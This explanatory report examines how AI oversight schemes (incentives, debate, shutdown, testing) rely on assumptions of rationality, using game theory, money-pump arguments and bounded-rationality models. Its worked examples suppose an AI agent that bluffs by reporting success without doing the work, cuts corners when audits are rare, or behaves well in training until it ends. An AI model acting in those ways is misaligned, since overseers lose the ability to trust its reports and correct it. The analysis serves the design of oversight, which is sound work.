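# Overseeing AI systems that are only approximately rational

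## What oversight assumes about the system it oversees

An oversight scheme is a procedure by which people, possibly with help from other AI systems, judge, reward, test or stop an AI system. Examples include a programmer reading an AI agent's code before it goes live, a company training a chatbot on scores from human raters, and an operator standing ready to switch a system off. The literature has no settled term for all these procedures. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which works before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the fact. They call the two together "supervision", and an oversight scheme as defined here can belong to either.

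Plain checking works while the overseer can follow what the system does. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), people must be able to monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary, but this is hard when agents work faster than any person, interact with one another and reach decisions in ways that nobody understands well. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that edits code in a complex system. Automatic tests can catch some faults, but watching the edits as they happen achieves little, because even the developers often do not know what a change will affect. Research on scalable oversight aims to address this problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the goal as finding methods that let weaker but trustworthy supervisors (people, smaller models, groups of imperfect evaluators) constrain a stronger system.

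### Three uses of rationality

An overseer who cannot check everything has to assume something about how the system chooses. The usual assumption is that it chooses rationally, meaning that it takes the option that best serves its aims, given its beliefs.

If a system is rational, an overseer who knows its aims and options can forecast its behaviour even in situations that nobody has observed. For example, a common worry in AI safety is that a system that knows it is in training, and whose aims differ from its trainers', has reason to behave as they wish until the training ends.

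Steering relies on the same assumption. A reward or penalty changes which option serves the system best, and the overseer counts on the system to switch. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. When an employer does not know what options a worker has, the best contract is linear, which in the simplest case means paying the worker a fixed share of the output. The worker in this model takes whichever option pays best. The result also requires that the worker has no option, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the employer, and AISI does not want to assume that about AI systems.

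Inferring a system's aims from its choices requires assuming that it acts on those aims. Economists make a similar assumption when they infer preferences from what people buy, since they can seldom measure utility directly. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) discusses this approach, which is called revealed preference. If a shopper always takes what she prefers, and she takes apples when pears cost the same, then she does not prefer pears. If she doesn't always take what she prefers, the purchase may have been a slip. Likewise, a tester who sees a model delete a log file and concludes that it aimed to hide something is assuming that the model always acts on its aims.

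### The terms, on one small table

To prefer one option to another, in the rough definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is to take it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Applied to an AI system, the word need carry no claim about feelings; it can stand for a stable pattern in what the system picks. Utility is a number that measures preference: the preferred outcome gets the higher number. When an option can lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this as

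EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A.

The distances between utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry under an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. An overseer who knows only how a system ranks outcomes therefore cannot always predict its choices under uncertainty.

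The other terms concern choices whose results depend on what someone else does. In the table below, a system has work to deliver, and an overseer decides whether to check that work. The system can work carefully, take a shortcut, or bluff, which means handing in nothing useful and reporting success. Each cell lists the overseer's utility first and the system's second. The numbers are invented, and all calculations from them are original to this report.

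| | Careful | Shortcut | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Skip** | 5, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 3 |

The overseer's payoff is 5 for careful work, 2 for a shortcut and 0 for a bluff, and a check subtracts 1. A check doesn't repair any damage, so it can help the overseer only by changing what the system does.

An agent's **best response** is the option with the highest expected utility, given what the others do or what the agent expects them to do. If the system puts the chance of a check at 25 per cent, careful work has an expected utility of 2, the shortcut 2.5 and the bluff 2.25, so the shortcut is its best response. At 60 per cent, the figures are 2, 1.8 and 1.2, so its best response is careful work.

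One option **strictly dominates** another if it is better whatever the other side does. Skipping strictly dominates checking here, since it gives the overseer a payoff 1 higher in every column. An option **weakly dominates** another if it is never worse and sometimes better. The shortcut weakly dominates the bluff, because the two have the same payoff when nobody checks and the shortcut has a higher one when somebody does. "Dominated" without further qualification means at least weakly dominated.

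According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a strictly dominated option is never a best response, whatever the agent believes, while a weakly dominated option can be one only if the agent rules out some possibility entirely. A system that is certain nobody will check loses nothing by bluffing. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a check, the shortcut has the higher expected value, 2.98 against 2.97 for bluffing. To rule out bluffing, an overseer therefore has to assume that the system chooses sensibly and is never certain it will go unchecked.

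Dominance reasoning also assumes that the agent's choice is independent of the state it faces. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows what happens when it isn't. A chooser can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the chooser would take both. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the closed box contains. Yet someone who treats the choice as evidence of the prediction expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both. Decision theorists still disagree about which calculation to use. An overseer who can run a copy of a system before deciding whether to check the original is much like this predictor.

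The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends. It lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Defenders respond partly with money pumps and Dutch books, which are, respectively, series of trades and sets of bets that are certain to leave an incoherent agent worse off. In AI research, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no single agreed definition of a rational agent.

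### Three equilibria, and how much rationality each demands

A **Nash equilibrium** is a combination of choices in which each side's choice is a best response to the other's. If neither side randomises, the table has two equilibria. The overseer skips in both, and gets 2 if the system takes the shortcut and 0 if it bluffs.

In a **dominant-strategy equilibrium**, each side has an option that is best whatever the other does. The game in the table has no such equilibrium, because the system's best option depends on whether the overseer checks, but a bonus can create one. Suppose an automatic test always runs, and the overseer pays the system 2 when the test recognises careful work. Careful work then gives the system 4 in both rows, more than any other option. The overseer still does better by skipping the check, and she keeps 3 after paying the bonus.

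In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one side commits first, and the other sees the commitment and responds. If the overseer commits to checking, the system's best response is to work carefully. She then gets a payoff of 4, twice what she gets in the better Nash equilibrium, even though checking is strictly dominated when both sides move at once.

A dominant-strategy equilibrium assumes the least about the system. With the bonus in place, the system only has to recognize that working carefully yields 4, which is more than any alternative. It will still work carefully even if it is quite wrong about how often the overseer checks, or has no belief about it.

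A Nash equilibrium requires accurate beliefs as well as rational choices. Suppose the system works carefully because it is sure the overseer will check, but the overseer doesn't. Both have chosen rationally given their beliefs, yet their choices are not an equilibrium, because the system would have gained from taking a shortcut. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. If two players have only probabilities about each other's choices, it is enough that both know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's probabilities. In that case, the probabilities form the equilibrium. With three or more players, the players' beliefs must also come from a common starting point,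 and their probabilities must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. But even common knowledge that everyone is rational is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash play, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory stresses. An overseer who predicts a Nash equilibrium is therefore making a claim about what the system believes, and evidence that the system is good at reaching its goals does not establish that claim.

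In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the overseer has a harder task than the system. The system moves second, so it sees her commitment and picks its best response. The overseer has to predict that response, so she must know the system's payoffs and trust it to find the best response. She must also make her commitment believable, because once the work is in, she would rather skip the check. The commitments that benefit her most leave the least room for error. If she commits to checking 55 per cent of the time, her expected utility rises to 4.45, but the system prefers careful work only slightly, with a payoff of 2 against 1.9 for the shortcut.

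### How the Alignment Project states the problem

The Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI, pays for work on two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them (UK AISI, *Our priority research areas*). UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million in August 2025, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* later reported £27 million for about 60 projects.

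*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes an entry headed "Bounded Rationality" in its agenda on game theory. The term goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that real agents decide with limited information, computing power and time. The paper applies this idea to AI agents and proposes calling an agent's behaviour correct if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do.

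According to UK AISI, researchers currently use some mixture of three methods to forecast the behaviour of powerful AI systems. They extrapolate from current, less capable models. They calculate optimal strategies in Nash equilibria, which suits agents with unlimited computing power. They also use complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve) to calculate optimal strategies for agents with limited computing power. The institute asks whether other approaches, from behavioural economics or elsewhere, would predict meaningfully different behaviour. It asks because researchers don't understand well how neural networks work or how they will scale, and because most research into their inner workings is empirical and so also relies on past behaviour.

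The complexity-theory method stays closer to the ideal than the word "bounded" may suggest, because its agents cannot compute everything but still pick the best strategy within their reach. Simon's decision-maker instead "satisfices", as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain, taking the first option that reaches a level it has set in advance. If such an agent takes the system's place in the table, with a level of 2 and no risk of a check, it bluffs if it considers the bluff first, but works carefully and forgoes the extra point if it considers careful work first. The outcome depends on the order in which it considers its options, which a payoff table does not include. Other departures are smaller: an agent may settle for an option within some small amount ε of the best (an ε-best response), choose better options only more often than worse ones (a logit response), or slip at a fixed rate (a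 tremble).

The agenda includes two narrower questions. The first is whether other models of bounded rationality would change the equilibria of debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The second is what "more capable" should mean in chains of oversight, where a series of AI models helps to align ever more capable successors, and whether some meanings would make the method harder or impossible. UK AISI also recommends studying cases in which both the overseer and the system have limits but the overseer's are much tighter.

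### Four schemes and their assumptions

Incentives, debate, shutdown and testing each assume rationality in a different way. For debate, the assumption is part of a theorem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the original result that, if the debaters play optimally, a judge with time for only modest computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In the other three, the assumption is more often implicit.

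| Scheme | How it works | What it assumes about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The overseer sets rewards and penalties so that the wanted conduct pays best | It finds its best response and takes it |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner | Both debaters play optimally, so each exposes the other's errors |
| Shutdown | Designers give the system preferences under which it gains nothing by resisting the off switch | Its choices follow those preferences, and it avoids dominated options |
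| Testing | The overseer watches the system in trials and forecasts its conduct in use | It chooses in a trial as it would in use, because it cannot tell them apart or has no reason to act differently |

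## The argument that capable agents avoid dominated choices

It seems to be one of the safest assumptions behind oversight schemes that a system avoids dominated options. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable agents will avoid such options and, beyond that, will choose as expected-utility maximisers do. The argument has four steps.

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, someone can lead the agent to a dominated outcome through a series of trades or bets.
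2. That outcome costs the agent something it values.
3. Training, competition or the agent's own corrections remove patterns of choice that cost it something.
4. Capable agents will therefore look like expected-utility maximisers.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility solely from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave the best-known popular version. He concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, so even a very capable system will fall short of it. But people may be unable to find where it falls short, so the system would look coherent to them.

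In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to set rewards for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. On one of the two readings they offer, "AI preferences" is only shorthand for coherent behaviour. They rely on a market version of the third step, expecting the pressure to make AI systems economically valuable to push future systems further towards coherent and stable choice.

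### A money pump and a Dutch book

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 who could have any of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she would accept a slightly lower salary for the better title. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A, then pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B and $20 to swap B for A. She now has A again but $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

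A professor who knew all the offers in advance could look ahead and stop at C, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean now tells the professor that she can pay $20 to keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap A for C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she would rather have A with $20 less. So she pays, even though she looked ahead and could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

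A Dutch book does the same to an agent's beliefs. For example, a system might assign a probability of 60 per cent to a software update containing a bug, 70 per cent to the tests catching the bug if there is one, and 20 per cent to both. The last figure should be 42 per cent (0.6 × 0.7). The numbers are Yudkowsky's and the software is invented. A bettor trades tickets with the system at the prices these probabilities imply, and each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The system buys ten tickets on a bug for $6 and ten on the tests catching the bug for $7, with the $7 refunded if there is no bug. It sells the bettor ten tickets on both happening for $2.

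| What happens | Tickets on a bug | Tickets on a catch | Tickets on both | System's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | −$6 | $0 | +$2 | −$4 |
| Bug, tests miss it | +$4 | −$7 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Bug, tests catch it | +$4 | +$3 | −$8 | −$1 |

The system loses in every row, although every price was fair by its own probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that a bettor can build a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities if and only if no single probability measure could have produced them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out this result.

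Yudkowsky also describes a money pump that exploits attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both preferences, because the second choice is the first one preceded by a coin toss. Someone with both preferences pays a penny before the toss to move a switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million option. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back. Like the dean's first pump, this one works only on someone who doesn't foresee the second payment.

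### What the theorems leave out

Each of these examples covers one kind of incoherence, and the first step of the argument needs all of them. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them proves it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they meet four conditions:

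- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

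This theorem is not about losses or exploitation. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links undominated policies to expected-utility maximisation, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

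Gustafsson offers money pumps for the first three conditions and something close to one for continuity. But his arguments for the three conditions other than completeness all assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it can't compare them. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, an extra dollar in either pot settles the choice. But if it can't compare a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album, an extra dollar with the egg may not settle the choice. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences. The agent can still choose between the two options by picking arbitrarily.

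Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. It shows that an agent cannot have cyclic preferences if it puts a price on every possible swap and cannot be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Shah had already noted that his set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had just left out some conditions, as people do when they describe a theorem in ordinary English.

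### Incomplete preferences and the memory they need

A money pump can also work against an agent with incomplete preferences. Let A be the egg with a dollar bill, A-minus the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but cannot compare B with either. It starts with A. Someone offers to swap B for A, and the agent accepts because it has no preference against the swap. The same person then offers A-minus for B, and the agent accepts again. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

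Unlike the professor, whose preferences required her to pay, the owner of the egg could have refused either swap without going against any preference. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing pump and grants that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may only end up trading the album for the egg and the dollar. He still considers it irrational for an agent to make both swaps, because it has then paid for something it could have kept for free.

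Thornley blocks the pump with a rule that the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B, and A-minus is worse than A, so it keeps B. It gives up nothing by keeping B, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

The rule provably never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. It may not take X, because X is worse than A, so it must take Y. This would go against its preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw both options would have taken A.

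Gustafsson's money pumps assume that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post in the same debate, objects that this amounts to assuming the agent has no memory. Whether rationality requires agents to ignore options they can no longer reach is still open to dispute. An overseer has the more practical question of whether her system will in fact follow something like Thornley's rule.

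*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the rule into a general procedure. The agent considers the plans still open to it, drops those its preferences exclude, and takes any remaining plan that no other acceptable plan dominated earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether or not the outcome depends on chance. The agent may still do badly if it cannot foresee all its options, but so may an agent with complete preferences.

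Following the procedure might gradually complete the agent's preferences, but Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose the options fall into three groups, and the agent can compare options within each group but never across groups. Then, under certain assumptions, including transitive preferences and no chance events, at least three options remain among which its choice is arbitrary, however many decisions it has made.

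One critic replied that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. Both sides have a point, because a forecaster can treat the mule as wanting hay once it has chosen, but cannot tell beforehand which way it will go. This difference matters most for schemes that use incomplete preferences to make a system indifferent to its off switch.

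All of this depends on the agent remembering what it turned down, which a system with a limited context (the text a model can take into account at one time) may not do. Suppose a company's purchasing agent prefers a storage contract at $1,000 to the same contract at $1,050, but can't rank either against a rival contract that is slower but keeps the data in the country. On Monday it swaps the $1,000 contract for the rival. On Thursday, in a new session with no record of Monday, it swaps the rival for the $1,050 contract. The company now pays $50 more for the contract it already had. A log of rejected offers would prevent this if the system read the log and applied the rule.

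Petersen also proves that, under certainty, an agent without memory can avoid every forcing pump, even if it considers each choice in isolation, so long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Such an agent can still end up worse off by chance. If it tosses a coin whenever it cannot compare two options, and an exploiter repeats each offer until the agent accepts, it will move from A to A-minus after four offers on average, by this report's own calculation.

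### What counts as a loss

The second step of the argument depends on what the agent values. If the professor enjoys giving money to deans, she has lost nothing. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, one of the essays collected on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, Shah argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can range over whole histories of the world. For example, a chatbot that answers every question with "seven" perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it does this and 0 to all others. The professor is likewise coherent if her favourite history is the one where she hands over $60 and keeps contract A. If every system is coherent in this sense, an overseer learns nothing from finding that a capable system is.

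Defenders reply that the argument has content once we specify what the utility measures. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people with less money. To avoid such waste, he has to spend as if each life had a consistent price (apart from complications with options too large for his budget). But the example assumes that he wants to save lives, which Yudkowsky says logic cannot prove.

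Another reply appeals to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Developers can run a model many times on altered inputs, and fitting an interesting utility function to all the responses is harder than fitting one to a single history. Gustafsson addresses a similar problem by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. On his view, no rational agent that holds A-minus could care whether it could have had A instead. That principle helps judge an agent, but it is a poor guide to a trained system, which may well react to differences that no rational agent would care about.

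These replies answer the objection, but they require the overseer to have a fair idea of a system's goals before coherence helps her predict anything. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but not because of coherence theorems. Andrews adds that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that many arguments that AI will seek power treat systems as something like expected-utility maximisers, which may not be an obvious choice.

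### What pressure removes

Even a real loss may be too small or too rare for training or markets to remove it. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet a money pump, and he thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet. But the third step of the argument is a prediction about training and markets, so it depends heavily on how often pumps occur.

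Suppose a money pump reduces a system's reward by 1 per cent when it appears, but appears in only one training episode in 10,000. Correcting the flaw it exploits would raise average reward by about one part in a million. If the pump never appears in training, correcting the flaw would not raise training reward.

Incoherent probabilities are easier to train away, because they can worsen a system's training score even when nobody bets against it. For example, a system might give a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails, while a trainer scores each forecast by its squared error. The two errors add up to 0.65 if the coin lands heads and 0.45 if it lands tails. Forecasts of 45 and 55 per cent would have reduced these totals to 0.605 and 0.405. (These figures are also original to this report.) Andrews cites an experiment that fits this pattern, in which Chandak and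 colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent with one another, although the training did not aim at consistency.

Preferences can't be scored this way, because nothing happens later to show that the egg was better than the album. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and these choices may be inconsistent. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that raters usually have to pick one answer even when they cannot compare the two. A rater in that position may pick differently on another day and so look irrational. Training on such choices gives a model no clear reason to fill the gaps in its preferences one way rather than another.

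Competition and self-correction can correct only losses that somebody notices. The market pressure that Bergemann and colleagues expect would presumably come from customers dropping purchasing agents that visibly waste money. But someone would have to compare Monday's contract with Thursday's to see the missing $50, and the agent could do this itself only if it had kept a record.

The four-step argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that pressure removes dominated choices that cause significant losses, happen often and are noticed. After such pressure, a system may still have preferential gaps, and it may still make dominated choices in situations that its training never covered. An overseer can extend the pressure by deliberately including such situations in training. Andrews similarly proposes generating large numbers of artificial choice problems and penalising a model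 for inconsistent answers.

In the earlier table of careful work, shortcuts and bluffs, the shortcut dominates bluffing, so if the strong conclusion holds, a capable system never bluffs. But when the chance of a check is 1 per cent, bluffing leaves the system only 0.01 worse off than the shortcut, and training under those conditions would hardly discourage it. At 60 per cent the gap is 0.6, and training could discourage bluffing more effectively.

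## Ways of being almost rational

Training removes large and frequent losses more readily than small and rare ones, so an overseer should expect a system to keep some habits that cause small losses. How often it takes the worse option depends on why it errs. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of agents that are not fully rational, and these attribute errors to different sources, namely tolerance for small losses, noise, slips, wrong guesses about other players, or limits on search, computing and experience.

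### One audit, three models

Suppose an AI agent can do a task honestly, for a payoff of 0, or cut a corner. Cutting the corner gains the agent 1 if there is no audit and loses it 9 if an audit catches it. If audits come with probability p, cutting the corner has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p. An ideal agent that knows p therefore works honestly when p exceeds 0.10. This example and all figures based on it are original to this report.

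An **ε-best response** is any option whose expected utility falls short of the best by at most ε. The economist Roy Radner used the idea in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) to study cartels whose firms are content to get close to their best responses. The error comes from tolerance, because the agent doesn't bother to pursue a gain smaller than ε. With ε = 0.5, honest work is the only acceptable option when p is above 0.15, and cutting the corner is the only acceptable option when p is below 0.05. Between those rates both options are acceptable, and the model does not predict which one the agent will take.

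A **logit response** is a noisy choice in which better options are more likely. The agent picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where U is expected utility, the sum runs over all options b, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes ever closer to a best response. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium from such choices, in which every player responds noisily and expects the others to do the same. As the noise shrinks to nothing, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

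Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the noise can stand for bounded rationality or for influences on the agent that an observer cannot see. Either way, errors are rarer when they reduce the agent's payoff more. In the audit example with λ = 5, an agent audited at a rate of 0.12 still cuts corners about 27 per cent of the time, because doing so lowers its average payoff by only 0.2. Reducing that to 1 per cent requires an audit rate of about 0.19, or about 0.56 if λ = 1.

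A **tremble** is an error that occurs with a fixed probability, regardless of the stakes. For example, an agent might misread an instruction or garble a command in 2 per cent of tasks, and so skip a step it had no reason to skip. More audits don't make these errors less frequent.

| Audit rate | Expected payoff from cutting the corner | ε = 0.5 | Logit, λ = 5 | Logit, λ = 1 | Tremble of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
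| 0.08 | +0.2 | Either option | 73% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.12 | −0.2 | Either option | 27% | 45% | 2% |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | Always honest | 1% | 29% | 2% |
| 0.56 | −4.6 | Always honest | Almost 0% | 1% | 2% |

The percentages are the shares of tasks in which the agent cuts corners. At 0.08, the trembling agent intends to cut corners but does honest work by mistake 2 per cent of the time.

Each model calls for a different remedy. The overseer can handle tolerance by adding a margin, auditing a little above 0.15 instead of a little above 0.10. Noise requires a larger margin, and she has to know λ to set it. If she assumes that λ is 5 when it is really 1, and audits at 0.19, the agent cuts corners in 29 per cent of tasks instead of the 1 per cent she expected. No audit rate prevents trembles. The agent slips about 20 times in 1,000 tasks, and audits at 0.19 catch only about four of the slips. The overseer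 therefore has to limit the damage that a single slip can do, for example by holding irreversible actions until someone approves them.

The margin against tolerance also depends on what the tolerance applies to. The figure of 0.15 assumes that the agent compares options one choice at a time, whereas formal definitions usually compare whole strategies, which may include randomising. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, give a game in which a player takes an option worth 1 instead of one worth 2 with probability ε. This is still an ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody could gain more than ε by switching, because the average loss is only ε. By the same standard, an agent with a tolerance of 0.5 could cut corners half the time at an audit rate of 0.20. A small ε limits the average loss but still allows rare mistakes that cause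 large losses.

The logit model's precise figures depend on an assumption about its noise. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without such an assumption a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game that a payoff table describes. Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with two options worth 1 and 2. Suppose the agent usually overrates the poorer option by 2 but occasionally underrates it by so much that its errors average zero. It will then usually pick the poorer option.

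Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. Under that assumption, the agent must take the better of two options at least half the time, which observers can check. No model of this kind would fit a system that cut corners in 60 per cent of tasks at an audit rate of 0.12, where cutting corners is the worse option. A system that training has pushed towards cutting corners could well behave like that.

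### How a small ε sustains a cartel

In the audit example, a tolerance of 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15. In a game with many rounds, a much smaller tolerance can change the outcome completely.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In an experiment from *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), both players get 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 14 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. If the players know they will meet exactly 100 times, both should defect in the last round. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In every Nash equilibrium, both defect in all 100 rounds and get 4 per round.

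Now suppose that one player cooperates until the other defects, and defects in round 100 regardless. The worst case is that the other player defects first. An ideal player would have defected one round earlier and earned 14 in that round instead of 10, a gain of 4. Our player also loses 4 in the round in which it cooperates alone, because it gets 0 instead of the 4 it would have got by defecting. Its total loss is at most 8, however long the game lasts, which averages 0.08 a round over 100 rounds. Friedman and Oprea take the general condition from a 1986 paper by Radner. With a temptation payoff x, a punishment payoff y and T rounds, waiting until the last round to defect is an ε-best response whenever ε exceeds (x + y − 10)/T.

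A tolerance of 0.1, or 1 per cent of the payoff from cooperation, is therefore enough for two players to cooperate for 99 rounds. Their average payoff rises from 4 to 9.94. (These figures are also original to this report.) It is still an equilibrium for both players to defect throughout, so the model now allows very different outcomes. In Radner's industries, a cartel can last for any given duration in equilibrium if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. If there are many firms and little time, all equilibria stay close to competition. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) found that in a class of finitely repeated games, very small tolerances support full cooperation until very near the end.

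People behave much as these results suggest. Friedman and Oprea paired students for periods of 60 seconds and varied how often they could change their choice. With a single choice per period, cooperation almost disappeared. When the students could switch at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent for most of the payoffs tested. With eight choices per period, it was less than half as high. In further sessions with between two and 60 choices, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the intervals became shorter. Shorter intervals spread the fixed loss of 8 over more choices, which fits Radner's condition, but the experiment cannot show that tolerance was the students' reason for cooperating.

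Mailath and colleagues show that the result depends on when the agent measures its loss. In their version, a player gains 1 by defecting in the last round, and players discount later payoffs. If the game lasts 300 rounds and each round counts 1 per cent less than the one before, that gain is worth slightly less than 0.05 at the start. A player with a tolerance (ε) of 0.05 that settles its strategy at the start can therefore plan to cooperate to the end. If it reconsiders in every round, the gain is worth the full 1 when it reaches round 300. In that case, for any ε below 1, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. An AI agent that writes a plan and follows it may therefore behave quite differently from one that reconsiders at each step, even if both have the same tolerance.

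Limited memory can have the same effect as tolerance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) reports Abraham Neyman's result that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, as long as that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A very small machine cannot count to the last round, so it cannot wait until then to defect.

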